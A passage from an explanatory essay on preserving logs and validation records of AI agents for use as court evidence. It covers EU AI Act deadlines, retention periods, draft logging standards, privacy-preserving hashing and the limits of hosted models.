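In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone these duties, most of which would have applied from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as policing and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. *Article 26*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same two dates for deployers.

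The duties have several exceptions. A system already in use before the duties apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26, for some products where other product law gives equal protection. The bank-records agent may fall outside the duties because the Annex III entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

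Six months is very short compared with the time litigation can take. The final rulings in *Wakefield* and *Hallinan* came ten years or more after the events they concerned, and some Horizon convictions stood for even longer. An organisation that deletes its logs at the legal minimum could comply with the Act and have none left when the first trial begins. For outputs that could lead to an accusation, it would be safer to keep the records until the time limit for suing has passed or, if a case starts, until the last appeal ends.

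The Act's other provisions do not solve this problem. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain systems, can order a company to retain documents, but only to check compliance with the Act, and it may use what it collects only for that purpose. Police must document in the case file each use of remote biometric identification on recorded footage, but Article 26 gives access to regulators and does not mention defendants. For some searches, police also need an authorisation, which they can seek up to 48 hours afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must delete the personal data from the search. Deletion protects the person's privacy but could destroy records that a wrongly accused person needs.

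Technical standards may fill in some details. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, has sections on which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and how long to keep them. It draws on a draft international standard that StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as setting common requirements for logging events in AI systems. Zhao reported that both drafts were still unfinished in late September 2026.

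Zhao also found a gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum audit fields record the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields would show that the accounting firm's agent searched the company register, but not that it misspelled the supplier's name.

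### Cost, privacy, secrecy and hosted models

Storing logs is usually the cheaper part. If a run makes 200 calls to the model and each takes 50 kilobytes to record, the total is 10 megabytes, about as much as a few photos. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source logging program that developers can attach to common tools with a few lines of code. The program records technical events alongside human decisions, such as who approved a new version and on what conditions. The paper shows that such logging is feasible but does not test it in a real dispute.

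Validation takes much more work, because someone has to establish the right answer for each test. At five minutes per payment, 60,000 tests would take 5,000 hours of an accountant's time, while 300 would take 25. A small firm can't reasonably do the larger study for one lawsuit. It can instead claim only that the agent finds payments worth checking, and have an accountant check all 37 against invoices and delivery records. Developers that sell the same system to thousands of firms have a much weaker excuse for not testing it thoroughly.

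Privacy is a more serious objection, since bank records reveal the affairs of people who have nothing to do with the case. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. In *aiAuthZ*, the server encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and later erases it, but keeps the hashes and the decisions. An auditor can still verify the chain and confirm, without seeing the personal details, that the server made a decision.

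A hash kept after the content is erased can still reveal that content if it has few possible values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million, and a computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The designer can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing and destroying that value when the content is erased. Erasure also prevents an opponent from checking whether the decision was right, so an organisation should suspend erasure for any records connected with a dispute.

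A company can protect trade secrets more easily in a log than in a courtroom, because it can publish a signed reference to a record, with a few harmless details and a hash, instead of the record itself. Ojewale and colleagues propose this method for sharing evidence between organisations. If a judge later orders disclosure under a protective order, the defence's expert can use the hash to check that the company has handed over the same file. A recorded hash of the running program would also have helped in *Caneiro*, where Adams could not confirm that the source code on the screen had produced the results. He would still have needed to build a working copy from that code and compare its hash with the recorded one. That comparison works only if the developer has made the build process repeatable.

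With a hosted model, the user can save the inputs and outputs but not the model itself. The user can partly make up for this by choosing a dated version, doing the repeat runs and error tests before the provider withdraws it, and inviting the opponent to test it before then too. A contract could require the provider to keep the model available, or at least to give notice before withdrawing it, much as Minnesota's contract for breath machines secured access to their source code. Few small customers could negotiate such a term, and repeat runs might differ even if the model stayed available.

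An open-weight model avoids most of these difficulties, though it may be less capable. The alternative is to make the evidence depend less on the model. If an accountant visits the address on each of the 37 invoices, searches the company register herself and traces the money to the bookkeeper's own account, she can testify to what she found. The court then has to assess her work and the bank's records, and the agent's output only explains why she looked at those payments first.
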